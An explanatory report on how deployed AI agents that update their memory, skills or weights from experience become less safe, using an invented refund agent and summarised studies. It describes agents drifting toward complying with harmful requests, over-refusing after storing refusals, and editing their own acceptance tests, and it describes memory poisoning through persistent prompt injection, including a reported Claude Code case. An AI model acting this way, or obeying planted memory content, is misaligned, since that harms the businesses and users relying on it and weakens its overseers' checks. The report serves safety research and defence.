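# Protecting the update channel when deployed agents learn from their own experience

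## How a deployed agent's experience changes its later behaviour

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. At each step it might look something up, run a program or send a message, then use the result to choose what to do next. Besides the model, an agent has instructions and permissions, and many agents also have a memory of earlier sessions and saved procedures. Some agents keep changing after release because events during use alter one or more of these parts. Users mostly welcome this, since the agent remembers a preference or stops repeating a mistake, but it also means the agent they are using is no longer quite the one its developer tested.

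Most language models do not change after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle in four stages: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The developer then stops adjusting them, tests the model and releases it. Conversations with users do not change the weights. Developers may train new versions on feedback about old ones, but they test each new version before releasing it. A safety report applies to the released model only because that model is identical to the one tested, so the report starts to go out of date once a model learns in use.

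The Initiative counts a system as a continual learner only if its weights change. An assistant that looks up a user's name in a stored note does not qualify, because the model stays the same. That is right about the model but too narrow for an agent, whose later behaviour may depend on the note. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead calls an agent "self-evolving" when its own observations, actions, feedback or records of past runs update something it will reuse, and so change what it does later.

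Other definitions are stricter. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) requires a lasting change in how the agent acts and some capacity to start learning on its own initiative. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) requires a signal that steers changes towards better performance, persistence across sessions, and an agent that decides for itself when and what to change. This second definition excludes an agent that merely appends every conversation to its memory, and a model that people retrain under their own supervision. These exclusions are unhelpful for protecting an agent, because an appended conversation can mislead it just as a carefully selected one can. The broader notion of an update channel covers any route by which what happens in deployment changes the agent's later behaviour.

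### The refund agent and its update loop

An online shop might use a service agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy, and then pays the refund, declines it or passes the case to an employee. Customers rate the conversation afterwards. The agent keeps notes in a memory, which is text that persists between sessions and returns to the model's input when it seems relevant. For recurring kinds of case, it writes skills, which are stored procedures in words or code that it can load and follow. Every night, the shop trains the model further on the day's best-rated conversations.

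The shop is invented, but its main weakness comes from an experiment. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a service agent that granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and from then on associated refunds with high ratings.

An update to such an agent passes through six steps.

1. The agent handles a case and leaves a trajectory, the record of what it saw, did and got back. Say a customer wants to return a kettle after fifty days, the policy allows thirty, and the agent pays anyway.
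2. Feedback arrives. Here it is a five-star rating. In other settings it might be a program that runs or crashes, or a verdict from the agent itself or from a second model.
3. The agent turns trajectory and feedback into a proposed update, for instance a note that late returns are fine when the customer is upset. Methods differ in how much they infer from one case: those compared in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) include plain summaries, rules drawn from a single episode, and rules that stay inactive until several episodes support them.
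4. An acceptance test, if there is one, decides whether the proposal takes effect. In *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026) the test can be a replay of earlier cases, a run on records held back for the purpose, or a limited deployment. A proposal that fails leaves the agent exactly as it was.
5. The system commits the update by writing it into the memory, the skill library or the weights.
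6. The agent reuses it. A month later the note about upset customers comes back when someone complains about a toaster, the agent acts on it, and a new trajectory begins.

Researchers divide the loop into slightly different stages. Lin and colleagues use bootstrap, propose, evaluate, commit and serve, where bootstrap is the initial set-up and serve covers both use and the collection of feedback. The separation between proposing an update and committing it matters most for safety, but many systems omit it. Only some of the methods in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* validate an update before committing it.

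Chen and colleagues also separate storing something from acting on it. The kettle note is harmless as a record of one conversation, but it does damage when the agent applies it as a rule in the toaster case. Permission to keep a piece of text therefore doesn't determine what that text may later influence. A good outcome doesn't determine this either, because a five-star rating is evidence that one customer was pleased, not that the shop has changed its policy.

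### The loop as a formula

Shao and colleagues compress the loop into one line, building on an earlier version by Gao and colleagues:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

The subscript t counts the tasks. θ (theta) is everything about the agent that its experience can change. Its four components are the model's weights M, the memory *mem*, the tools T and the workflow W. T includes any skill stored as code. W is the order in which the agent calls its model and tools and, where several agents cooperate, what each agent passes to which others. The trajectory of task t is τₜ (tau), and rₜ is the feedback on it, which may be a number or a written comment. The update procedure f takes the current agent and one task's trajectory and feedback, and returns the agent that will attempt the next task.

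In the refund agent, a new note changes *mem*, a coded skill changes T and the nightly training changes M. Lin and colleagues use the same equation but widen the memory term to cover standing instructions, user profiles and procedures written in words. A single update may change only one of the four components. Lin and colleagues write that a self-evolving agent has no immutable anchor, since every component can change, including the logic that checks the others. That holds for the most general agent the equation allows, but a particular agent may have fixed weights and a fixed workflow and learn only through its notes.

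The single letter f hides the acceptance step. Chen and colleagues open it up. In their account the trajectory and feedback first yield a set of candidate updates, Δₜ. A selection rule picks one of them, δ*, and "no update" is among the options. A separate operation then applies the choice:

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, δ*), with θₜ₊₁ = θₜ if the choice is to change nothing.

Selection depends on the candidate's estimated usefulness and on whether the system has authorised it. A design that only estimates usefulness will keep whatever worked, including anything that worked because it broke a rule.

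The agent in state θₜ produces the trajectory τₜ, so each update also shapes the evidence for the next one. After two tasks the agent is f(f(θ₀, τ₀, r₀), τ₁, r₁), where τ₁ already depends on what the agent learned from τ₀. A refund agent with a mistaken note in favour of refunds pays more of them and collects more five-star ratings, which appear to confirm the note and give the agent more grounds for writing similar ones.

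The other property is the purpose of f. Shao and colleagues describe the designer as choosing f to maximise Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ), the agent's summed performance over all its tasks. Gao and colleagues let the performance measure include accuracy, speed or robustness. Compliance with the refund policy counts only if somebody builds it into u or into the acceptance test.

Lin and colleagues point out that parts of f can also belong to θ. For example, if the refund agent is allowed to edit the set of old cases used to test its proposals, it can change the standard they are tested against as well as its own behaviour.

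### Stored text and changed weights

The four components reduce to two main routes. Experience can change text or code that the agent stores outside the model, or it can change the weights. Researchers currently lean towards stored text. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning as a matter of managing context, meaning the text placed before the model. In the longer run, agents will probably use both routes, because some memories are more efficient to store as text and others to distil into weights, as *angles of attack for continual learning safety* argues.

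| | Stored text or code | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| How readable the change is | A person can open the note or program and read it | Nobody can reliably read a lesson off the numbers |
| How far it can go | The length of the model's input and the unchanged model set limits; code can add new actions | No built-in limit on the distance from the tested version |
| How easily it is undone | Delete or restore the item | Restore an older copy of the whole model; no reliable way to take out one lesson |
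| How many users it reaches | Usually one user, team or project | Usually everyone who uses that model |

Text does better on every row of the table, but by less than the table suggests, because a reviewer can read a note without foreseeing its effect. A reviewer with four thousand notes to check would pass "The customer was upset, I refunded the kettle, five stars", since nothing in it looks alarming. Summaries make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues warn that when an agent condenses its records, the link between a stored rule and the events behind it can be partly lost.

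Text can also change an agent's behaviour more than one might expect. When Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent strategies that it had distilled from its own past work, without changing its weights, the share of harmful requests it declined fell from nearly all to little more than half. Code can change behaviour further, because a new program can give the agent an action it did not have before. Even so, the operator can return to the tested model by removing the stored text and code, whereas continued training can move the model itself arbitrarily far from the version that passed testing.

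That difference also affects how easily a change can be undone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares deleting a harmful document to fixing a reference, and removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery. Lin and colleagues likewise call weight changes irreversible, in the sense that nobody can roll them back precisely. An operator that saved an earlier version of the model can reload it, but loses everything else the model has learned since. Removing the influence of chosen training examples while keeping the rest is called machine unlearning, and the efficient methods for it are approximate. Deleting text can also be incomplete, because a note may already have given rise to a skill or an entry in a shared file, and these survive the note's deletion.

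A change's reach depends more on how the developer designs the system than on the medium that stores the change. A skill library shared by all the shop's agents spreads a bad procedure as widely as retraining would. A developer can also confine a weight change to one client by training an adapter, a small add-on that loads only for that client. In the usual arrangements, reach still differs as the table shows, with a customer's note affecting that customer's next conversation and a night's training affecting every conversation the next day.

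The two routes also reinforce each other. A note that favours refunds makes the refund agent more generous, customers rate those conversations highly, and the shop's nightly training selects them as examples. By the time an employee finds and deletes the note a week later, training has already built the habit into the agent's weights.

### Drift, poisoning and prompt injection

Drift is a change in behaviour that builds up through updates without anyone choosing it. The Initiative illustrates it with a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' satisfaction. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them are security professionals or annoyed developers with an honest purpose. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns that objections usually come from legitimate users, and it refuses less often even though no one has attacked it. Chen and colleagues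 identify the selection step as a possible cause, because a system that keeps rewarding local success can retain lessons whose safety depended on the circumstances they came from.

Poisoning means deliberately feeding the update channel material meant to change what the agent does later. The word comes from research on training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, still ties it to the training stage, where the adversary inserts malicious data or tampers with the training process. This is too narrow for agents, because text can enter a memory without any training. The security organisation OWASP accordingly lists "Memory & Context Poisoning" among its top risks for agents.

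Both differ from a prompt injection that ends with its session. A prompt injection exploits the way applications combine trusted instructions and untrusted text into a single input for the model. It is indirect when the attacker places the text in something the model will read, such as a web page or document, instead of typing it in. Suppose a customer's message to the refund agent contains a sentence posing as an order from the shop's management, and the agent wrongly refunds the price of a kettle. If nothing from that session enters the memory, the skills or the training data, the injection does not change how the agent treats later customers.

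If the agent saves the false order as a note, the injection becomes poisoning, and the attacker does not need to return. Lin and colleagues conclude that an outsider who can only talk to the agent may be able to corrupt it lastingly, which would otherwise require breaking into the developer's supply chain. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) reports a case in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Researchers at Cisco found that hostile content from one project could reach the agent's memory and settings and influence its work in other projects, even after a restart. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, the instructions to which the model gives most weight. This closed the path that Cisco had found, but the agent still had a memory.

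Drift and poisoning can be hard to tell apart afterwards. Suppose the shop's manager finds a note in the refund agent's memory that customers who mention a broken seal need no receipt. The agent may have picked this up from a few honest complaints, or a fraudster may have staged the complaints to produce it. The wording and the losses would be the same in either case. To find out which happened, the manager would have to know which conversations the note came from, and most notes do not include this unless somebody has designed the memory to record it.

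## Memories and skills that the agent writes for itself

An agent can get better at its work without any change to its weights, because a language model's output also depends on its input. If the refund agent's input includes a sound procedure for checking damage claims, it will handle the next claim better. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" to mean the software and settings around a model, such as its instructions, memory and tools. The paper gives several reasons for improving the harness rather than the model. This can cost less than retraining, and it works even when the operator rents the model from another company and has no access to the weights. People can also compare versions of the harness and see what changed.

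The process starts with a record of a task. Suppose a customer reports that a kettle arrived broken. The refund agent opens the order, searches the courier's website for a delivery photo, finds none, and eventually finds the photo in the warehouse system. The full record is long and mostly useless for later cases, so a model reduces it to a short note that delivery photos are in the warehouse system, not on the courier's website. The agent stores the note under a brief description such as "checking damage claims".

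A month later someone reports a cracked toaster, and the system searches for stored items that resemble the new case. Many systems do this by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from text. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system inserts the best matches into the model's input, and the agent goes straight to the warehouse photos. If the warehouse later moves its photos, the agent has to revise the note, or it will keep looking in the wrong place.

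*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 works on agents with lasting state and finds that they concentrate on accumulating and retrieving that state. Fewer deal with governing it, recovering from errors in it or giving it up.

### From Voyager to ACE

Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, was an early design of this kind. The language model GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program to carry it out and runs the program in the game. It then uses error messages and reports from the game to try again. A second instance of GPT-4 judges from the state of the game whether the program achieved the task. If it did, Voyager adds the program to its skill library, and if four rounds fail, it moves on to another task. For each new task, it retrieves the five most relevant programs from the library, and new programs can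 build on old ones.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the earlier agents in the comparison. That figure reflects the whole system, so runs without the skill library better show what the library contributed. In a new world, starting with nothing, the full system made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts and needed 19 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded twice and needed 36 rounds. The library made no clear difference for simple stone tools (11 rounds with it, 9 without), presumably because there was little earlier work to build on. Three attempts per test give only a rough idea of the size of these effects. The library also helped another agent, AutoGPT, complete some tasks it had always failed, so a stored skill can be useful to an agent that did not write it.

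Success is easy to check in Minecraft, where the pickaxe is either in the inventory or not, but it is often harder to check on a website. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had a language model read each trajectory and judge whether the agent had done what the user asked. The agent extracted short routines, called workflows, from the runs judged successful and replaced specific details with placeholders, so that a search for dry cat food became a search for any product. Each workflow contains a description of its goal and the steps, including the reasoning behind each action. The agent could also build new workflows from earlier ones. After learning to find a place by its name on a map site, it extended the routine to look up the place's postcode.

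On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, the agent with workflows completed 35.5% of tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that had no human-written knowledge of the sites. The effect of the workflows may be larger than this 12-point gap, because the earlier agent scored only 15.0% when it received web pages in the same simplified form as the workflow agent. The self-written workflows also did slightly better than 14 workflows that human experts had written for this benchmark, which reached 33.0%.

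WebArena builds many of its tasks from shared templates, so a routine learned on one task might nearly solve another from the same template. To test for this, Wang, Mao and colleagues kept only one task per template. The workflow agent still completed 33.2% of these tasks, while the comparison agent completed 20.5%.

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, object that an agent that remembers only its successes misses what it could learn from its failures. Their agent also uses a language model to judge each run, but it draws strategies from successful runs and warnings from failed ones. Each memory item has a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson, written in general terms instead of as a sequence of clicks. On WebArena, the method raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with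 Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Workflow memory did much less for these newer models when Ouyang and colleagues tested it alongside their own method, ReasoningBank. Scores rose 0.9 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell 0.9 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Perhaps the newer models already managed the routine steps and had more to gain from general advice. Whether failed runs help also depends on the method. On the shopping tasks, adding them raised ReasoningBank's success rate from 46.5% to 49.7% but lowered workflow memory's from 44.4% to 42.2%. Workflow memory is designed to extract routines worth copying, so it can't make good use of failed ones.

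The judge in ReasoningBank was right only 72.7% of the time on those tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy and found that the agent's success rate was similar when the judge's accuracy was between 70% and 90%. This suggests that judge errors in that range have little effect on performance, but the benchmark counts only completed tasks, so it would not show the harm if a judge marked the refund agent's fifty-day kettle refund as a success.

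ReasoningBank simply adds each new item to the store. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing memory that a model rewrote in full after every task. At one step the memory held 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same agent scored with no memory.

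Their alternative, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of separate short entries, each with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or harmed. A Generator attempts the task and marks which entries were useful or misleading. A Reflector identifies what went right and wrong, using evidence such as whether the code ran. A Curator turns the lessons into new entries or corrections. An ordinary program, not a language model, then merges these into the playbook, so one bad rewrite cannot erase the rest. ACE improved results on agent tasks by 10.6% on average over the methods it was compared with. Zhang and colleagues used the same model in all three roles, so the gain did not come from a stronger model teaching a weaker one. But splitting the work this way does not provide an independent check, because an error the model makes as Reflector can go straight into the playbook.

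### Agents in everyday use

In these four designs, the program around the model determines when to write, either after every task or after every apparent success. Two open-source personal agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, leave more of that decision to the agent.

Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, runs on the user's own machine and can answer through messaging services such as Telegram or Slack. The company's *Persistent Memory* describes two small files that the agent edits by adding, changing and removing entries. One holds up to 2,200 characters of notes on the agent's surroundings, local conventions and lessons learned. The other holds a user profile of up to 1,375 characters. Hermes copies both files into the system prompt at the start of each session and doesn't update that copy until the next one. A new note is therefore missing from the prompt for the rest of the current session, but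 is then included in every later session, whether or not it is relevant.

Hermes also turns its experience into skills and improves them as it uses them, according to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that nothing inspects or approves the content before Hermes writes a new skill file. Lin and colleagues did find a security scanner in Hermes, but it stopped almost nothing on this route.

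OpenClaw separates rough notes from lasting ones. The agent keeps a daily file of observations and session summaries, which it can search but which is not automatically added to its input at every turn. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a background process called "dreaming" later distils useful material from the daily files into a long-term memory file. OpenClaw's generated instructions also encourage the agent to record lasting facts while it works. In the version that Dash and colleagues studied, the agent saw stored memories only when it called a search tool, and it had no way to turn its own finished tasks into skills. In such a design, both useful and bad notes can go unread if the agent does not search for them.

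Nous Research advertises that Hermes "gets more capable the longer it runs". That may be true, but the gains reported for Voyager, workflow memory, ReasoningBank and ACE come from benchmark tests of research prototypes, not of Hermes.

The large laboratories' coding agents can also load skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the format, which comes from Anthropic. A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts, templates, reference material or worked examples. The agent finds and opens the relevant skills itself. Li and colleagues ran skills in this format in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and counted about two million skills that users had shared. Anthropic also provides a tool, skill-creator, that lets an agent write its own skills. Because a skill is a folder of files, an agent loads one the same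 way whether it was written by an expert, a stranger or the agent itself.

### Four routes into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways an agent writes something lasting, based on what triggers the write and who or what determines its content.

The simplest route is an explicit instruction. A customer writes, "Please remember that I prefer store credit", and the refund agent stores the preference. The instruction triggers the write and supplies the words, so the model does not judge whether the note is true or worth keeping. On the other three routes, the model infers what to store.

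A standing write policy is an instruction in the system prompt to save certain kinds of information whenever they turn up. Suppose the shop has told its agent to save anything relevant to future refunds. While working on one complaint, the agent reads a supplier's email about a faulty batch of kettles and saves the batch number, though nobody asked it to save that particular detail. Dash and colleagues observe that such policies are often vague, with words like "relevant" or "important", so in practice what goes into the memory depends on how the model interprets those words.

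Compaction happens when a conversation nears the model's input limit or a session ends. The system has the model summarise the history and keeps the summary. A long argument over a dishwasher might shrink to "two failed deliveries, refund and voucher agreed". If the customer had demanded the voucher and the agent had never agreed to it, the summary no longer shows that. Compaction instructions typically don't require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, so the summary can mix the shop's policy with a customer's version of it. According to its documentation, OpenClaw runs an automatic "memory flush" before it summarises a long conversation.

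The last route turns a finished task into a procedure. Suppose the courier's tracking page is down and the refund agent settles a claim by emailing the depot. It recognises the workaround as reusable and writes a skill for refunds without tracking data. The trigger arises during the work itself, such as a new sequence of steps, recovery from an error, a correction by the user or simply success. If an employee had told the agent to write this skill, Dash and colleagues would count it as an explicit instruction, even if the file were identical. They consider procedures the most consequential thing an agent can write, because a skill directly governs what the agent does next, whereas a fact only informs its reasoning.

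All four routes typically lack a check between the decision to write and the write itself. Hermes, which writes more freely than OpenClaw, was also easier to poison.

### Self-written and curated skills

SkillsBench provides the most direct comparison between skills that people prepare and skills that agents write. It contains 87 tasks from eight fields, including software engineering, finance and natural science, and programs check the results. Li and colleagues first ran 18 combinations of model and harness with and without curated skills, which human contributors had selected or written from existing expertise. They rejected any skill that gave away the solution to a particular task. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved. The gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7. Li and colleagues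 suggest that skills help most where the model's training covered the necessary procedures poorly. Compact skills with at most three parts did better than exhaustive ones.

They then had three of the combinations write their own skills with skill-creator before attempting each task.

| Agent and model | Pass rate without skills | Change with self-written skills | Change with curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
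| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. The trajectories showed several causes. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had just written, sometimes it spent effort on writing skills instead of on the task, and sometimes it confidently wrote a skill that was wrong. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), an earlier version of SkillsBench found a smaller average loss of 1.3 points.

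The agents in SkillsBench were not learning from experience, which may explain why its result differs from the gains from workflow memory and ReasoningBank. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, they wrote each skill after seeing the task and used it immediately. They had no record of earlier attempts to draw on, and no later tasks where the skill could make up for the effort of writing it, which can be significant. In a simulated office job described by Wei and colleagues, Codex built its own spreadsheet tools and used about 16% more tokens on the first task, but by the fifth it had saved about 110,000 tokens in total. These figures come from a single demonstration, and its two sets of results differ on exactly how many tokens the first task took.

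Self-written skills do far better when a system keeps improving them. *Skill∞* (2026) started from a generic skill and automatically optimised it for the SkillsBench tasks. The agent passed 60.7% of them, compared with 56.4% with curated skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with unoptimised skills it wrote itself. Wei and colleagues report a larger effect on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, where optimised skills raised GPT-5.5's score from 37.4% to 79.7%. Optimising both the skills and the harness brought the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano to 77.6%.

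Models can therefore write skills as good as those of human experts, at least where a program can check whether the task succeeded, but they cannot yet do so reliably in one attempt. Writing good skills is harder for the refund agent because a star rating is a poor substitute for a program that checks the answer.

### Learning new things and keeping old ones

Changing a model's weights to teach it something new can damage what it already knows. Researchers describe this as a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to keep old ones. Storing a new lesson as a text note leaves earlier notes intact, but a model can take only so much text as input. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) show in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that old and new experiences then compete for retrieval. As a result, an old lesson may remain in the store but never reach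 the model. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) traces part of the problem to the write policy. A loose policy lets the agent learn quickly but fills the store with duplicate and conflicting entries.

How much an agent appears to gain from memory also depends on the order and content of its tasks. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared sequences built so that later tasks could reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones with ordinary sequences, where such reuse wasn't guaranteed. The sequences built for reuse showed clear differences in how well various memory designs learned. On the ordinary sequences and on held-out tasks, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. The refund agent probably falls somewhere between the two, because many of its cases are alike but a lesson about broken kettles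 may not help with a disputed card payment.

*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) measures the two sides of the trade-off, stability and plasticity, separately on sequences of related tasks whose details occasionally change. Stability is the gain on the first task after a change, when the agent has only its older knowledge. Plasticity is the gain on the tasks that follow, as the agent gets feedback on the new variant. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent that kept a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and agents that just kept the history in their input adapted fastest. Over the whole benchmark, keeping the plain history worked better than the dedicated memory systems. This is possible only while the history fits into the model's input, but it is a baseline that a more elaborate memory should have to beat.

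Some of the interference comes from sharing one store across different kinds of work. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on a sequence of code repair tasks from several recurring families. The agent stored a skill only after it had passed tests, and retrieved it only for tasks in the family where it had been learned. With the same skills in the store, restricting retrieval raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a further 27 comparisons with the tasks in random order, the separated memory beat a shared one by 0.063 and an agent that never learned anything by 0.055. The shared memory therefore did slightly worse than no learning, even though every skill in it had passed its tests.

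## How harmless experience makes an agent less safe

Experience can make an agent better at its work and less safe at the same time. Suppose the refund agent stores only lessons from honest customers' cases. Even if nobody attacks it or changes its weights, those lessons may make it more likely to help a customer who wants to cheat the shop. Several research groups have measured this effect. It appears in nearly every model they tested, but its size varies widely, and a few recent models resist it in some tests.

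### Attack success before and after ordinary tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran the most direct test. They built agents on seven language models, filled the agents' memories with lessons from harmless tasks only, and measured the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests the agents carried out. One memory design, Agent Workflow Memory, held routines from all 812 WebArena tasks and stayed fixed during testing. The other, ReasoningBank, grew as the agent worked through 106 of those tasks. The harmful requests came from BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful requests for browser agents, and from 657 web cases in another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simulated household, with 269 harmless tasks for learning and 269 hazardous ones for testing.

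With Agent Workflow Memory, the attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three sets of harmful requests. On BrowserART, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the household requests, it rose from 21.2% to 29.0% for GPT-4o and from 30.1% to 39.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increases on Agent-SafetyBench were smaller, between 1.8 and 6.7 percentage points.

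Claude's increase on BrowserART was only six requests, which could be chance, but it is unlikely that all 21 comparisons would move in the same direction by chance. GPT-4o graded the responses, including those of the agent built on it, though Zhao and colleagues report that its verdicts correlated strongly with human ones. Most of the weaker models' unsafe behavior was present before they had any memory. Qwen3-8B carried out 65 of the 100 BrowserART requests without it.

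Longer inputs can make a model perform worse regardless of their content, so the length of the retrieved notes alone might explain the result. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra detail in the agent's instructions, keeping the input the same length. The table shows attack success rates on BrowserART for the five models in this comparison.

| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank | Padding instead of experience |
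|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 53% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 79% | 68% |

With padding, the agents stayed close to their starting level, so the content of the notes must account for most of the increase.

Because ReasoningBank keeps growing, Zhao and colleagues could also track the decline in safety over time. The attack success rate rose early and then levelled off, and none of the seven models returned to its starting rate. In the longest run, an agent built on Qwen3-32B went through more than 800 harmless tasks, and its rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. This small change in a single model suggests that the problem doesn't correct itself, but it is weak evidence that the problem keeps growing.

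### A bias towards action

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call execution bias. An agent that has met only harmless tasks has had nothing to refuse, so its memory describes how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them.

One household agent was told to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved three lessons from earlier tasks: activate the key components, locate objects before moving them, and break a task into steps. All three are sensible, and none mentions fire. The agent explained why each lesson applied, then planned to light the candle and put it in the cabinet.

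Three annotators assigned a main cause to each case in which retrieved experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, half the cases came from generic procedures, such as opening one thing and then placing another. Another 45% came from actions that are harmless in most settings but dangerous in this one, like lighting something. The remaining 5% were less worrying, because the experience had only fixed the format of the agent's answers, which let it complete tasks it used to fail. This cause was much more common in the household setting, where it accounted for 38.9% of Claude's cases. Some of the responses counted as safe were therefore failed attempts, so part of the measured loss of safety is a gain in competence.

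In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by changing what the stored text contained. They gave skills for harmless work to agents built on five fairly small models. On average, the agents' success on harmless tasks rose by 10.3 points. The share of harmful requests on which they took at least one unsafe action also rose by 10.3 points, from 43.1% to 53.4%. Of 50 runs that the skills turned from safe to unsafe, 24 broke a safety rule without completing the harmful task, so a measure of attack success would not have counted them.

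With one model, Qwen3-30B, Zhang and colleagues then deleted the step-by-step procedures from the skills and kept the descriptions. Unsafe actions fell by 7.7 to 19.4 points, depending on the benchmark. Deleting the descriptions instead had mixed effects. Unsafe actions were also 5.9 to 16.0 points higher with skills than with the raw records of the runs behind them. Turning a record into a skill changes its length and wording as well as its structure, so we can't tell from this comparison which change caused the increase. Still, both results are what we would expect if the procedures are the main problem. Skills written by human experts also raised unsafe actions, by 12.7 points, so the problem isn't limited to skills the agent writes itself.

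Over 100 rounds, an editing model revised the skills using only results from harmless tasks. Success on such tasks rose by 9.6 points, but unsafe actions rose by a further 4.9 points. The process did not reward unsafe behaviour, but it selected for procedures that worked, and these also worked for harmful requests.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that retrieving more items can in itself make an agent less safe. GPT-4o behaved less safely when it retrieved more items per task, and an agent built on Qwen3-14B did worse with seven or nine items than with one or three. Other evidence suggests that relevance matters more. When Zhang and colleagues supplied randomly chosen skills from the same library, the average rate of unsafe actions was 43.4%, almost the same as without skills. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personal memories. Harmless memories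 about topics such as money troubles raised attack success mainly for harmful requests on the same theme, and left it stable or lower elsewhere. These findings are compatible, since a retrieval system that returns more items usually returns more relevant ones. A note on settling refunds without a receipt could make the refund agent more helpful to a fraudster, while its notes on delivery photos would probably make no difference.

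### Storing refusals as well

If a memory without refusals makes an agent too willing to comply, storing some refusals might help. A deployed agent will eventually meet harmful requests, so it will have refusals to store. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience and manually set the memory to keep only the refusals from those tasks, only the successful executions, or both.

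Storing the executions made the agents even less safe. Storing refusals held the attack success rate down, even when the memory also contained executions, but success on harmless tasks dropped because the agents began to refuse things they should have done. In the household setting, the mixed memory fell between the other two: it was safer than executions alone and more useful than refusals alone.

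*Membrane* (2026) reports the same trade-off in a memory built for defence, which learns from the requests it handles in service. Learning cut the success rate of one persuasion attack by 39.4 percentage points, but wrongful refusals increased in 11 of 12 test runs, in one case from 5.1% to 17.0%. This may be because a stored refusal is as easy to misapply as a stored procedure. If the refund agent has stored its refusal of a claim without a receipt, it may later refuse an honest customer who has lost theirs.

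An agent that complies with harmful requests and learns from them is even less safe. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mixed malicious tasks into the experience of 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm during harmless tasks in a new session. The experiment assumes an attacker writes the malicious tasks, so it is closer to poisoning than to drift.

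### Ratings, tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues found similar losses in other parts of the agent. The coding agent mentioned earlier, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, had distilled strategies from three rounds of repairing software. These strategies cut its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the attack success rate from 0.6% to 20.6%. The attack success rate rose less than the refusal rate fell because the agent often neither refused nor produced code that did the harm. Telling the model to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

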